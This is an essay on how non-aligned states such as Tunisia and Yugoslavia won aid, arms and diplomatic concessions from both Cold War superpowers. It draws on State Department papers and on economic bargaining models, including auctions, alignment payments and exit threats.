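# How Non-Aligned States Won Concessions from Both Cold War Superpowers

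## The Cold War rivalry and the states outside its alliances

In September 1957 Tunisia asked the United States for small arms and made clear that it would look outside the West if refused. Two months later, according to Time's *A Handful of Guns*, two US Air Force transports landed near Tunis with 500 rifles and 50,000 rounds of ammunition, despite protests from France, an American ally. In exchange, Tunisia promised to keep the weapons for its own defence and not to pass them to the rebels fighting French rule in neighbouring Algeria.

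Between 1948 and 1991 a number of weak states did the same, often on a much larger scale. They obtained aid, arms and diplomatic support from the United States or the Soviet Union, and sometimes from both, by keeping open the possibility of turning to the other. Political scientists call the period bipolar because these two superpowers were so much more powerful than every other state. Two such powers could divide the world between them, but each also worried about every country the other might win over, and a government that understood this could use it to bargain. What the government received counts as a concession only if the superpower would not have given it without a rival. Some famous shipments of wheat and weapons may not meet this demanding definition.

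### Two blocs and a wave of new states

By the mid-1950s each superpower led a military alliance in Europe. The United States and eleven other countries had founded NATO in 1949, and the Soviet Union set up the Warsaw Pact with its Eastern European dependents in 1955. Washington had also encouraged anti-communist pacts in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. In these arrangements, a patron supplied aid, arms or protection in return for a client's political or military support.

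Meanwhile, the European empires were breaking up. India and Pakistan became independent in 1947, Indonesia won Dutch recognition in 1949, Tunisia and Morocco left French rule in 1956, and seventeen African countries gained independence in 1960 alone. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and just over 100 at the end of 1961. Most of the new states were poor and had small armies, and few wanted to come under another foreign power's control so soon after independence.

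### Why Moscow came late

For some years these governments had little to bargain with, because only one superpower was interested in them. Stalin did not believe in neutrals. Wilkison (1961), in *Soviet Policy Toward the Underdeveloped Countries*, a study for the CIA, traced the doctrine to September 1947, when Moscow founded the Cominform to coordinate foreign communist parties. Andrei Zhdanov's keynote speech there described two hostile world systems and left no room for a third position. Stalin apparently took governments like India's for temporary arrangements that popular pressure would soon sweep aside. In 1948 communists launched strikes and armed revolts across Asia, in newly independent states as well as in the remaining colonies. The authorities crushed nearly all of them, Indochina being the great exception. It is hard to play Moscow off against Washington while Moscow is encouraging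 people to overthrow you. (Yugoslavia, which Stalin threw out of the Cominform in 1948, is the early exception, and its bargaining began with the West.)

Some hints of a change came before Stalin died. At a UN economic meeting in Singapore in September 1951, Soviet delegates abruptly offered Asian countries machinery in return for raw materials, though Wilkison thought this seemed more like propaganda than policy. Stalin kept rebuffing neutral governments that tried to broker a compromise in Korea, which spoiled any attempt to befriend them.

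Stalin died in March 1953, and within six months his successors had offered money to the UN's technical assistance programme and announced a "good neighbor" policy. Most of the best-known steps followed in 1955. In February the Soviet Union agreed to help finance and build a steel plant at Bhilai in India. In June the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, visited the Soviet Union, where propagandists who had once attacked him as pro-imperialist now praised him as a spiritual leader of Asia. In September Egypt announced an arms deal with the Soviet bloc. At the end of the year Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, and Nikolai Bulganin, the premier, toured Asia and signed agreements on trade and credits. At the party congress of February 1956 Khrushchev made aid to Asia, Africa and Latin America an important part of Soviet foreign policy.

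Wilkison attributes the reversal to the failure of the revolts and to the Korean War, which had shown that many Asian governments disagreed with the West about war and peace. A self-assured nationalist government would reduce Western influence whether or not it was communist. Wilkison also thought Soviet leaders regarded the arrangement as an interlude, perhaps a decade long, before socialism predominated. Leaders who believed this could tolerate a good deal of ingratitude, but by early 1959 Khrushchev was implying that he would want more consistent support for Soviet foreign policy in exchange for Soviet favours.

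The Soviet aid programme was still small in early 1957, when only a handful of countries had agreed to extensive aid. But the Soviet Union only had to supply enough countries to make other governments' threats to seek its aid believable.

### Non-alignment and neutrality

In April 1955 twenty-nine Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. They shared a hostility to colonialism, but Pakistan, Turkey and the Philippines belonged to Western pacts, and communist China also attended, so the conference's frequent description as the birthplace of non-alignment is a little misleading. Non-alignment, a narrower project, took shape afterwards around Nehru, Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt and Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia. *Belgrade, The 1961 Non-Aligned Conference* (Ancic, 2017) describes their meeting on the Yugoslav islands of Brijuni as the groundwork for the founding summit. Twenty-five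 states took part in that summit, which *The Foreign Office on Yugoslavia and the First Congress* (Vukman) dates to 1–6 September 1961.

A preparatory meeting in Cairo had set the criteria for who could attend, and they were looser than the word "non-aligned" suggests. According to *The Non-Aligned Movement*, the movement's own description of itself, a member could have a military agreement with a great power, belong to a regional defence pact or even host foreign bases, as long as it had not made the arrangement "in the context of Great Power conflicts". Almost any government could argue that its arrangement met this condition.

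Non-alignment was very different from neutrality in the legal sense. A permanently neutral state such as Switzerland undertakes to stay out of other countries' wars, and the law of neutrality obliges it to refuse both sides the use of its territory in wartime. A non-aligned state accepted no such duties. It stayed outside both superpowers' military alliances and claimed the right to deal with each, including the right to take sides on any question and buy weapons from any willing seller. It also did not have to be even-handed. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing as the Belgrade summit opened, and the delegates responded so mildly that Jack acknowledged a "double standard" in *Belgrade*, a sympathetic pamphlet.

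The difference between neutrality and non-alignment matters a great deal for bargaining. Switzerland had in effect promised never to join either camp, so it could not credibly threaten to join one. Both superpowers knew that the governments at the Belgrade conference had made no comparable promise.

### What each side had to trade

Weak states wanted money first of all, as grants or as soft loans, which carry low interest and long repayment periods. They also wanted arms, which a former colonial ruler might refuse to supply, and a powerful friend at the United Nations when they quarrelled with a neighbour. They wanted all this without conditionality, the practice of making aid depend on what the recipient does. Competition between donors helped them resist such conditions. Devpolicy's *All (geo)politics is local* (2024) explains in a review of research on Cold War aid that a donor that insists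 on its conditions may push the recipient towards a competitor, and recipients who know this may not believe the donor will insist.

In return they could offer bases, or a vote in the General Assembly, where every member has one regardless of size. Some lay beside a shipping route or a superpower's border. Some offered prestige. If India grew richer with Soviet steel mills or American advice, its success would advertise the Soviet or American way of running an economy. The easiest thing to offer was denial, which meant staying out of the other camp. Denial required little of a government, which could keep offering it, and to both superpowers at once. US intelligence analysts expected something like this from Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* predicted that, while drawing close to the Soviet bloc, he would try to keep a Western presence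 in the country, partly to improve the prospects of aid from both.

Each of these states was a collection of groups with their own aims rather than a single shrewd bargainer. The historian David Engerman, whose book on aid to India Raghavan, Bhagavan and colleagues (2018) discuss in *Roundtable Review*, writes that constituencies in the recipient countries "used the Cold War as a development weapon". These included planners and ministers who courted a foreign donor partly to win arguments at home.

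Much American help came as food. *Public Law 480* (PL 480, 1954) let the president sell surplus crops to "friendly nations" for their own currencies, so a country short of dollars could pay for wheat in rupees, for example. The United States then spent the money on its local expenses, lent it back for development or put it to other uses Congress had approved. Congress defined a friendly nation as any country except the Soviet Union and those under the control of the world communist movement, so neutral states qualified. It also told the president to use the law to make friendly nations independent of trade with the Soviet bloc.

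PL 480 owed at least as much to American farmers as to the Cold War. USDA's *P.L. 480 Concessional Sales* (1970) recounts how farm surpluses piled up again as the Korean War ended; by 1961 the United States held enough wheat to cover 2.3 years of domestic use. Between 1954 and mid-1969 it exported crops worth $18.2 billion under the law. India took $4.3 billion, Yugoslavia $1.0 billion and Egypt just over $0.9 billion. Among American allies, Pakistan took $1.3 billion and South Korea $0.9 billion. These totals do not show how much countries gained from non-alignment, because India had several times Pakistan's population and the United States had surplus wheat to dispose of anyway. Changes in the terms and sudden stops and starts in shipments are better evidence of bargaining.

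### A test for leverage

The wheat shows the general difficulty. A neutral country receives aid during the Cold War, and it is easy to conclude that the Cold War explains the aid. Leverage means something more specific, the ability to obtain a concession by making refusal costly to the other side, and a case for it has to answer three questions:

1. Did the state signal, in public or in private, that it might turn to the rival?
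2. Do the patron's internal papers give that possibility as a reason for paying?
3. What did the state give up in return?

Tunisia is a good first case because the bargain was small and the American papers are detailed. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, from mid-September 1957, carries a personal message from the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, to the French foreign minister, Christian Pineau. Dulles wrote that the Tunisians had told Washington they would feel compelled to look to non-Western sources if it did not help them. Three weeks later they sounded different. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, October 2, 1957*, the Tunisian defence minister, Bahi Ladgham, assures Dulles that Tunisia does not intend to accept Russian or Czech arms. Ladgham then describes 400 soldiers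 near the frontier who have no rifles and who listen to foreign propaganda while French grenades fall on them. This was also a threat, though an unusual one, because it suggested that Tunisia's rulers were loyal to the West but might not be able to stay loyal, or to stay in office.

Dulles had already accepted that argument. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* contains a further message to Pineau, in which Dulles said he worried less about Tunisian pressure on Washington than about the pressure on President Habib Bourguiba at home, which would force Bourguiba to take arms from "most undesirable sources". These messages are weaker evidence of motive than they look, because Dulles was trying to persuade the French and the Soviet danger was the argument most likely to work on them. Correspondence among American officials is better evidence. A note to the State Department's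 *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Tunisia* quotes the American ambassador in Tunis, who reported on 9 September that the country's pro-Western orientation was deteriorating rapidly because of what Tunisians saw as a Western arms blockade. The ambassador added that a promise of American equipment would vindicate Bourguiba's pro-Western policy, so rewarding a friend was also part of the motive.

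One document seems to contradict this. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, September 26, 1957*, an American official tells the Tunisian ambassador that reports of an arms deal between Tunisia and Egypt had not affected the American decision, which came first. The dates support this only for Egypt, since Dulles was already worrying about Soviet arms two weeks earlier. Officials also don't want to tell a client directly that threats work. In December, Pineau urged President Eisenhower not to yield to "blackmail". The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the NATO Heads of Government Meeting* summarises the president's blunter answer, which was that the United States had refused arms to Egypt and Syria, and they had turned to the Soviets.

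Tunisia gave up little in return for the arms. It promised not to let them leave the country, but when France offered to supply the arms itself if Bourguiba would also turn down a gift of Egyptian rifles, he refused, *Time* reported. Otherwise, Tunisia offered only statements of support. Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, whose government had also sent guns, quoted some of these to Parliament, including Bourguiba's statement after the delivery that Tunisia's solidarity with the West was now total (Hansard 1957). Lloyd said the arms were enough for one battalion. The deal hurt Washington mainly by badly angering France, whose delegation walked out of a NATO parliamentarians' conference.

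The United States might eventually have sent some of the rifles anyway. It was already giving Tunisia economic aid and had agreed to survey its security needs before the crisis broke. The Soviet alternative most plausibly led Washington to send the rifles sooner and made it more willing to offend France by doing so. That is a concession, though a more modest one than the phrase "playing off the superpowers" suggests.

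Eisenhower's answer also suggests how the test can undercount concessions. Once Egypt had gone to the Soviet bloc for arms, every other government in the region benefited, because American officials could imagine it doing the same without hearing a threat. When a patron makes a concession before anyone asks, historians have no signal to find.

### What the archives hold

The second question is much easier to answer for Washington than for Moscow. For the Kennedy years alone, 1961 to 1963, the State Department has published 25 volumes of foreign policy documents and 5 microfiche supplements. Nothing comparable exists for the Soviet Union. Engerman worked in American, Soviet and Indian archives, yet Amit Das Gupta, one of the reviewers among Raghavan and colleagues, observes that Soviet decision-making often remains obscure, partly because historians lack the private papers of the people involved.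 Some records have surfaced indirectly. Wolff's *The Drama of the Plenums* discusses transcripts of the Central Committee's closed meetings, including the June 1957 meeting that backed Khrushchev against rivals in the leadership who had just tried to remove him. The text of Khrushchev's *Speech by Comrade Khrushchev at the 6th PUWP CC Plenum, Warsaw* (1956) comes from a Polish archive.

Wilkison, writing in 1961, had even less evidence and inferred Soviet motives largely from speeches, journals and conduct, so the word "apparently" appears often in the study. For many Soviet deals, historians still have the contract and the machinery but no document in which a Soviet official explains the price. The small number of documented Soviet concessions is therefore weak evidence that Moscow made few.

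## Why two rivals would pay a third party: bargaining models

The simplest model of a government bargaining between two superpowers is an ascending auction, in which bidders raise their offers until only one is left. Suppose the United States would pay up to 100 units for a country's support and the Soviet Union up to 60. Both bid until the price reaches 60, when Moscow drops out and Washington wins for slightly more. If Moscow's limit falls to 10, the price falls to about 10, even though the country is worth just as much to Washington. If Moscow's limit stays at 60 and Washington's rises to 500, the price stays at about 60 because no other bidder is raising it.

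The less interested bidder therefore sets the price. A weak state's leverage depends on what each superpower would pay for that particular country, and two equally strong superpowers may care about it very unequally. Overall strength only limits what a superpower could pay, so bipolarity by itself did not give weak states leverage, even though each superpower could outbid everyone except the other. A poorer superpower can still drive up the price in the few places it cares about.

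Long's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022) reaches a similar view by a different argument. It argues that the number of great powers in the world matters less to a small state than its relations with the few much larger states it deals with most. It also says a small state should ask how much an issue matters to a great power's policymakers, and whether they agree among themselves. Disagreement complicates the auction model, which assumes that each bidder has a single valuation. A superpower modelled as willing to pay 100 may in fact have a defence ministry that would pay 200 and a legislature that would pay nothing.

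A government's own preferences also affect the price. If the country's leaders like Washington enough to accept 20 less from it, Washington can win with an offer of 40 instead of 60. If they favor Moscow by the same amount, Washington has to pay 80. An openly pro-Western government therefore gets less from Washington, which gives it a reason to seem less pro-Western than it is.

Part of the price is compensation rather than a concession. Even with no rival bidding, Washington would have to pay something for an air base that local voters resent. If the host government values its lost popularity at 15, it would refuse any offer below that. If the price is 60, the rival's presence accounts for at most 45 of it.

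An auction has one winner, yet some governments took aid from both superpowers. One explanation is that each superpower was paying to keep the country from joining the other. Suppose each would gain 10 if the country joined it and lose 40 if the country joined its rival. Moscow would pay up to 10 more for the country to join it than for the country to stay neutral, so Washington has to pay about 10 to keep it neutral. Moscow likewise has to pay about 10, and the government collects 20 without joining either side. Neither superpower has to pay close to the 40 it fears losing, because its rival would pay only 10 extra to win the country over.

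### Carrots, sticks and a country's own leanings

Governments also seldom sell all their support to one superpower. They may vote with Washington on one resolution and with Moscow on the next. In *Hegemonic Competition with Carrots and Sticks*, the economists Meyer and Wesseler (2025) model political alignment as a number, *a*, that runs from 0 for complete alignment with the Soviet Union to 1 for complete alignment with the United States.

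Each country has a preferred alignment, π, which it would choose if nobody interfered. Moving away from π makes the government worse off, and the loss grows without limit near either end of the scale, so no country in the model sides with one superpower on everything.

The superpowers have two tools for moving the country's alignment. "Carrots" are payments, meaning loans and grants of all kinds, including military aid. The American payment is c and the Soviet one is c* (a star marks every Soviet quantity). "Sticks" are threats to cut off trade. Each superpower announces a line and threatens sanctions if the country's alignment falls on the wrong side of it. Meyer and Wesseler define a superpower's power over a country as the economic damage those sanctions would do, a narrow definition that leaves out military force. Payments cost the superpower money, but a threat costs it nothing if the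 country gives way.

The superpowers choose their payments and threats at the same time, and the country then picks its alignment. The result is:

log(a / (1 − a)) = log(π / (1 − π)) + β log c − β* log c* + Power − Power*

The left side is the log odds of the country's alignment. It is 0 when a is 0.5, about 2.2 when a is 0.9 and about −2.2 when a is 0.1. The right side adds up the country's own leaning, the effect of each superpower's payments and the difference in their trade power. The coefficients β and β* measure how well American and Soviet payments work, respectively.

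If the two superpowers have equal power, pay the same and get equally good results from their money, their influences on the country cancel out. The country ends up exactly where it wanted to be and its government keeps both payments, which is about the best outcome non-alignment can produce.

Payments shift a country's alignment very little, however. Meyer and Wesseler estimate β at about 0.02 to 0.05 for the Cold War. With β = 0.04, doubling American aid to an evenly balanced country moves it only from 0.5 to 0.507.

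### How much a superpower pays

Let v be the value Washington puts on moving a country all the way from Moscow's side to its own. Washington chooses c to maximize va − c, so it keeps paying until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of alignment.

To see how much alignment another dollar buys, start with the equation above. A small increase in c raises the log odds by β/c for each dollar. A small increase in the log odds raises a by a(1 − a) times as much. Multiplying the two gives βa(1 − a)/c, and Washington stops when v times this equals 1:

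v × βa(1 − a) / c = 1, and so c = βva(1 − a)

With β = 0.04 and v = 100, Washington pays 1 when a is 0.5. It pays 0.36 when a is 0.9, and only 0.04 when a is 0.99. The same steps for Moscow give c* = β*v*a(1 − a), so Moscow also pays most in the middle. (Alignment itself depends on the payments, so the formula describes where everyone ends up, and Washington could not simply look up a and write a cheque.)

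The term a(1 − a) produces the hump that Meyer and Wesseler predict, in which total payments rise and then fall as the balance of trade power over a country shifts from Moscow to Washington. Where one superpower dominates, extra money does little to change the country's alignment, so the weaker rival gives up and the stronger one has little reason to be generous. Political parties likewise spend most in swing states. Payments peak where the country is equally inclined towards both sides overall, which may not be where trade power is equal. A government that leans towards Moscow therefore attracts the most money when Washington has more trade power over it than Moscow does.

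This model disagrees with the auction about how much Moscow's valuation affects Washington's payment, which is important for leverage. Here it affects the payment only through a, and with β this low, Moscow's money hardly changes a. The table below shows what happens as Moscow's valuation falls while Washington's stays at 100. It assumes a country with no leaning of its own, equal trade power on both sides, and β and β* of 0.04.

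| Value to Moscow | Auction price | Washington's payment in the Meyer-Wesseler model | Moscow's payment in the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The payment levels in the two models are not comparable, since a country sells its entire support in the auction but only a slight shift in support in the other model. The more important difference is that Washington's payment collapses in the auction as Moscow loses interest, while in the other model it stays almost the same whether Moscow is a serious competitor or has nearly withdrawn. Meyer and Wesseler observe that the two superpowers respond fairly little to each other when payments are this ineffective. They also use the model to simulate the closing of USAID, the American aid agency, and find that even with American aid almost gone, Chinese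 aid to much of Africa falls by only about 5 to 10 per cent.

Aid that fits the formula therefore isn't necessarily a concession. Much of it may be what a superpower would spend to sway a wavering country no matter how little its rival spent. The auction model is probably the better guide to big choices that are hard to reverse, such as whose weapons to build an army around. The formula suits routine votes and statements.

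Nobody can observe v, either. Meyer and Wesseler infer it by working backwards from the aid, so a country at 0.5 that receives 1 must be worth 100. This assumes that superpowers spent the right amount and spent it for political reasons. If Washington shipped wheat to India to get rid of a farm surplus, this method would make India's strategic value look high. Meyer and Wesseler accept that their figures for the benefits of aid are upper bounds because they ignore economic and humanitarian motives. The hump is a fairer test of the model because it concerns which countries got the most, which can be checked without knowing v, provided that v doesn't rise and fall with trade power for some unrelated reason.

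### Why an equal rival blunts threats

A rival superpower can help a neutral country even if the country never receives a payment. Suppose that Washington has a trade power of 2 over the country, in the units of the equation, and Moscow has none. Washington can raise the country's log odds of alignment by 2, which moves its alignment from 0.5 to 0.88. It can't push further because obeying would then hurt the country more than losing American trade.

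If Moscow has a trade power of 1.5, the country can refuse Washington and fall back on its Soviet trade, but it risks losing that trade if it gives Washington too much. Washington can extract only the difference of 0.5, so alignment stops at 0.62. As in the auction, the weaker rival's power determines the terms. If Moscow's power is also 2, neither superpower can extract anything by threats. A demand that Washington drops because the country can turn to Moscow is as much a concession as a shipment of rifles, but it does not appear in the aid statistics.

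Meyer and Wesseler treat trade power as fixed, which is reasonable over a few years, but superpowers can change it over longer periods. In *The Great Game* (2026), the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model two superpowers changing it. Their work rests on the idea, summarised in *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026), that bargaining power depends on outside options, which can be manipulated. A party's outside option is what it can get elsewhere if the bargain fails. For a country facing demands from one superpower, the outside option is the other superpower.

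In *The Great Game*, allies can buy from only one superpower, while "boundary" countries can buy from both. When the two superpowers sell similar goods, each tries to contain the other by restricting sales to it and pressing boundary countries to buy less from it. This can help boundary countries because the two sets of demands partly cancel out, and each superpower may also make its own industries more attractive to build up its power. When the superpowers sell very different goods, they tend to accommodate each other, and boundary countries may end up worse off.

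Clayton and colleagues have the United States and China in mind, which trade with each other far more than the United States and the Soviet Union did. But Congress had a similar aim for PL 480, which used cheap wheat to make trade with the Soviet bloc a less attractive outside option for friendly nations.

### Offers that only the winner has to honour

In Meyer and Wesseler's main model, both superpowers spend their money regardless of what the country then does, much as companies do when they lobby. A superpower could instead promise a payment and make it only if the country delivers. Under that rule, Washington pays 60 in the opening auction, and Moscow pays nothing because it lost.

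In *Buying Supermajorities*, Groseclose and Snyder (1996) model two buyers who compete for votes in a legislature by making conditional offers. The buyers move in turn, and whichever is losing always gets a last chance to attack the other's majority, so the first buyer has to make that attack unprofitable. Suppose two of three voters make a majority and the rival is willing to spend 60. If the first buyer pays only two voters, the rival can get the third for almost nothing and needs to win over just one of the others. Each of the two therefore has to receive 60, for a total of 120. If the first buyer pays all three, the rival has to win over two of them, so 30 each is enough, for a total of 90. Paying the extra voter saves the first buyer 30. By the same logic, a superpower worried about the UN General Assembly might sensibly pay governments whose votes it didn't need.

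The rival in this example spends nothing, but the winner pays the full 90 only because of the rival's bid. Leverage is therefore hard to measure from aid figures, which omit the losing bid. A country that received aid from only one superpower may still have played the two against each other very well. To find out, historians need a record of the offer that Moscow or Washington never had to honour.

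*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2009) models the exchange of aid for changes in the recipient's policy. In the model, the deal benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens. Their 2016 article considers competing donors, and there too, according to Meyer and Wesseler, only one side ends up paying.

Meyer and Wesseler object that this doesn't fit the Cold War, when many countries received aid from both superpowers. But conditional offers can produce two payers if the country makes many separate choices. Each superpower pays for the ones that go its way. In this version Washington's expected payment is

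βva(1 − a) / (1 + β(1 − a))

With β = 0.04, v = 100 and a = 0.5, this comes to 0.98, where the original formula gave 1. When Meyer and Wesseler compared the two versions across 10,000 simulated sets of values, the results were practically identical. If payments worked far better, with β = 1, Washington would pay about 17 under conditional offers and 25 otherwise. But at the low values of β that Meyer and Wesseler estimate for the Cold War, we can't tell from aid totals whether a superpower was paying for particular favours or paying without conditions and hoping for favours in return.

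Conditional offers also need a donor who is prepared to withhold the money, and competition between the superpowers made that hard to believe.

### When an exit threat is believable

An exit threat is a stated or implied threat to turn to the rival superpower. A patron can ignore it unless the government would be better off leaving than staying on the present terms. Suppose those terms are worth 10 to the government, the rival would give it 30, and it would lose 15 by changing patrons. Leaving is then worth 15, so the threat is credible and the patron has to raise its support to about 15 to keep the client. If the government would lose 25 by changing patrons, leaving is worth only 5 and the patron can ignore the threat.

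Changing patrons can be difficult. Spare parts for the old patron's weapons may stop arriving, and officers who trained in one superpower may distrust the other. A conservative ruler may also fear communists at home more than meager aid from Washington. These obstacles tend to grow the longer a country relies on one supplier, so a client that has been loyal for twenty years may no longer be able to threaten credibly to switch.

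A patron can only guess at these costs and at what the government wants. Luongo (2024), in *Playing Hard to Get*, models a recipient that signals its policy preferences before the donor makes an offer. When recipients lose little enough by sending a misleading signal, those who already agree with the donor sometimes hide it to get more aid. A donor who understands this should discount a speech about neutrality and pay more attention to acts that would hurt a loyal client, such as inviting in a rival's military mission. Such acts may also make it easier to leave the patron later, because they build contacts and train officers.

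Once a government has changed sides completely, it can no longer threaten to do so, and its leverage over the new patron depends on whether the old one would take it back.

Tunisia's government warned in 1957 that it might fall. Such a warning can work even when the patron is certain of the government's loyalty. The patron then has to judge whether the government is as fragile as it claims.

Even a believable threat may fail. Suppose a patron values keeping a client at 40, and the client demands an extra 5 to stay. The patron should pay if this is the only demand it will face. If ten other clients hear about it and each extracts another 5, the patron would pay 55 in total, so it does better to refuse and lose the client. The same reasoning applies to a client that will return next year with a larger demand. A patron with a fixed budget can also set its clients against each other, and Delgado-Vega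 and Pantoja (2026) model two great powers dividing such budgets between two smaller countries.

Patrons can try to avoid setting a precedent by paying quietly or by giving another reason for the payment, as Washington may have done with Tunisia. But refusing sets a precedent too, as Eisenhower knew from Egypt and Syria. After a few such refusals, other clients may conclude that they can leave, and the patron then has to give up more to maintain its reputation for firmness.

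### Collusion and seizure

The superpowers could have saved a lot of money by not competing. In the earlier auction, the price was 60, but a lone buyer could have had the country for 15. If Moscow agrees not to bid, Washington saves 45 and can pay Moscow, say, 20 of it. Both superpowers are better off, and the country receives 45 less. They could also collude without paying each other, by leaving one country to Washington and another to Moscow.

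But Moscow could take the 20 and then quietly offer the country 16, winning something it values at 60. Washington would have to trust Moscow not to do this, and the country has an incentive to invite the offer. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which both parties would gain by cooperating but each does better by cheating.

Williams (2023), in *Can Washington and China Cooperate in Foreign Aid?*, thinks the problem may often be worse than that. In Williams's model, donors differ in their resources, their priorities and whether their aid helps or undermines the other's goals. Cooperation was possible even between donors with no goals in common, but it was hardest between donors with some shared and some conflicting goals. In those mixed cases, a move to cooperation that should have made the donors better off collectively left at least one of them worse off half the time. A donor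 who loses from the agreement needs compensation as well as trust to join.

*A Strategic Political Economy of Aid* models two donors and two recipients, and also seeks to explain why efforts to get donors to collaborate keep disappointing. Fuchs, Nunnenkamp and Öhler (2013) argue in *Why Donors of Foreign Aid Do Not Coordinate* that donors hold back because they are competing for export markets and political support. Neither study is specific to two hostile superpowers, but if donors with much less to fear from each other fail to coordinate, Washington and Moscow would presumably have found it very difficult.

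Rivalry between donors also has drawbacks for recipients. *Donor Competition for Aid Impact, and Aid Fragmentation* (Annen and Moers, 2012) models donors who each want their aid to have more impact than the others'. These donors spread their budgets across many countries, and the resulting inefficiency is greater when their budgets are more equal. Evenly matched donors may therefore give more governments a second offer to bargain with, but make each offer less useful.

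A superpower can also take what it would otherwise have to buy. If Washington could install an obedient government at a cost of 30, it would have no reason to pay the existing one 60. A superpower will therefore pay no more than it would lose by taking control, counting the soldiers, the damage to its reputation and the risk of a clash with its rival. The rival's protection raises that limit, so it can be worth a good deal even to a country that takes no aid from the rival.

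Valuable territory may not bring leverage. A country on a superpower's border may be very valuable to it, but such a country is also often easy to invade, and the other superpower may be too far away to help. The more a superpower values a country, the more it would pay, but also the more it would risk to avoid paying. In Meyer and Wesseler's model, the option of invading does not limit what a superpower would pay, and they leave countries at war with a superpower out of their data.

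### Predictions for the evidence

The models lead to several expectations that case histories and aid statistics can check:

- **A rival loses interest.** In the auction, a patron's payments fall even if it cares about the country as much as before. In the Meyer-Wesseler model they hardly change. Détente is a cleaner test of this than the Soviet collapse, because the disappearance of a rival also removes much of the reason to value a country's alignment at all.
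- **A country sits between the superpowers.** It should receive more than an equally valuable country that depends heavily on one of them or firmly supports it. If allies that could not leave did just as well, then something other than the exit threat, such as a patron's fear that they would collapse, was producing the aid.
- **An offer from the rival becomes more plausible.** The patron's terms should improve soon afterwards, and its internal papers should mention the offer. If the terms improved before anyone had reason to expect an offer, the rival probably wasn't the cause.
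- **A government carries out its threat.** Its leverage should shrink unless its former patron is still willing to deal with it.
- **Force is cheap.** Where a superpower can intervene at little cost and its rival is unlikely to respond, a rise in the country's strategic value should make intervention more likely, and may not bring the government any more aid.

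## Yugoslavia after the break with Stalin, 1948–1961

Yugoslavia had not sought another patron when it lost Soviet backing in June 1948. Laković and Tasić point out in *The Tito–Stalin Split and Yugoslavia's Military Opening toward the West, 1950–1954* that Josip Broz Tito had been one of Stalin's staunchest followers. He was also on terrible terms with the United States. Yugoslav forces had shot down two American transport planes in August 1946, and Tito was helping the communist side in the Greek civil war.

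Stalin objected mainly to Tito conducting his own foreign policy. Igrutinović writes in *The Scope and the Relevance of the US Economic and Military Aid* that the Yugoslavs had discussed a union with Bulgaria without asking Moscow, and that they kept aiding the Greek communists after Stalin had decided to stop. They also pressed their claim to the Italian port of Trieste while Italy's communists were trying to win an election. On 28 June 1948, the Cominform expelled the Yugoslav party.

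A blockade followed. Cannon (1949), in *The Ambassador in Yugoslavia (Cannon) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the Soviet Union had announced it would cut its trade with Yugoslavia by seven-eighths. By August, as Kirk (1949) wrote in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, the Eastern European governments were ending their trade with Yugoslavia one by one, and the Yugoslav army was weakening because its weapons and supplies had come from the Soviet Union. The Soviet government wanted Tito overthrown and was offering him nothing at this point.

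### "Keeping Tito afloat"

Cannon thought the quarrel was a matter of principle on which the two sides could not compromise. He argued that if Tito fell, the Cominform was ready to use force and the West was not, so a pro-Western government could not replace him and the choice was "Tito or a Moscow tool".

President Truman approved looser controls on exports to Yugoslavia on 18 February 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson explained why a week later in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Yugoslavia* (1949). He argued that Tito's defiance was eroding Soviet power from inside, but that the boycott might soon make Tito's position desperate. Pressing him to soften his dictatorship would weaken him at home and help the Cominform remove him. Washington therefore dropped political liberalisation as a condition before it had lent him any money. That September, the *Department of State Policy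 Statement* (1949) distinguished Washington's long-range hope for a democratic Yugoslavia from "the short-range objective of keeping Tito afloat".

Acheson did want one thing, an end to Yugoslav help for the Greek guerrillas, whom the United States was paying the Greek government to fight. Igrutinović says the United States relaxed its export controls in exchange for this, but Acheson's telegram suggests a looser bargain. In it, he told Ambassador Cannon not to demand a firm commitment yet. Once Tito had seen some American goods arrive, Cannon was to point out how odd it was for Washington to supply him while he supplied the guerrillas.

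In July 1949 Tito announced that he was ending his support for the Greek communist rebels. The Spectator's *Tito Turns West* (1949) reports his explanation that the rebels were too mistaken and ineffective to be worth supporting and that he was not trying to please the Americans. This was partly face-saving, but he had his own reasons to stop, since the Greek communist leaders had sided with Stalin against him. By August a UN commission had found that Yugoslav aid "has diminished and may have ceased", according to a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Yugoslavia* (August 1949). The concession was valuable to Washington, and Tito probably gave up little by making it.

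### Loans, then grants

The first sums were small. In July 1948 the United States released $60 million of Yugoslav gold, keeping $17 million in other deposits as compensation for American property that the communists had nationalised. In August 1949 the US Export-Import Bank lent $20 million for mining equipment. The World Bank added just under $3 million.

Even so, Yugoslav negotiators could be tough. In a May 1949 telegram, Cannon reported that they had threatened to break off trade talks with Britain unless it lent them about £11 million. The British delegation was inclined to offer £6 million, and wondered how much the West as a whole ought to pay to keep Tito afloat. But Yugoslavia needed the trade agreement much more than Britain did.

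Yugoslavia's harvest failed in 1950, and Congress voted emergency food relief. American, British and French officials met in London the next spring to plan more regular aid. The State Department's *Final Report of the Tripartite Official Conversations Concerning Economic Aid to Yugoslavia* (1951) put grants and loans by the end of 1950 at $121 million from the United States, $48 million from Britain and $4 million from France. Yugoslavia still could not pay for its imports, and the report put its likely deficit for the eighteen months to June 1952 at up to $265 million. Yugoslavia already had $140 million towards this, and the three governments would cover the remaining $125 million with grants. The United States would pay 65 per cent (about $81 million), Britain 23 per cent and France 12 per cent.

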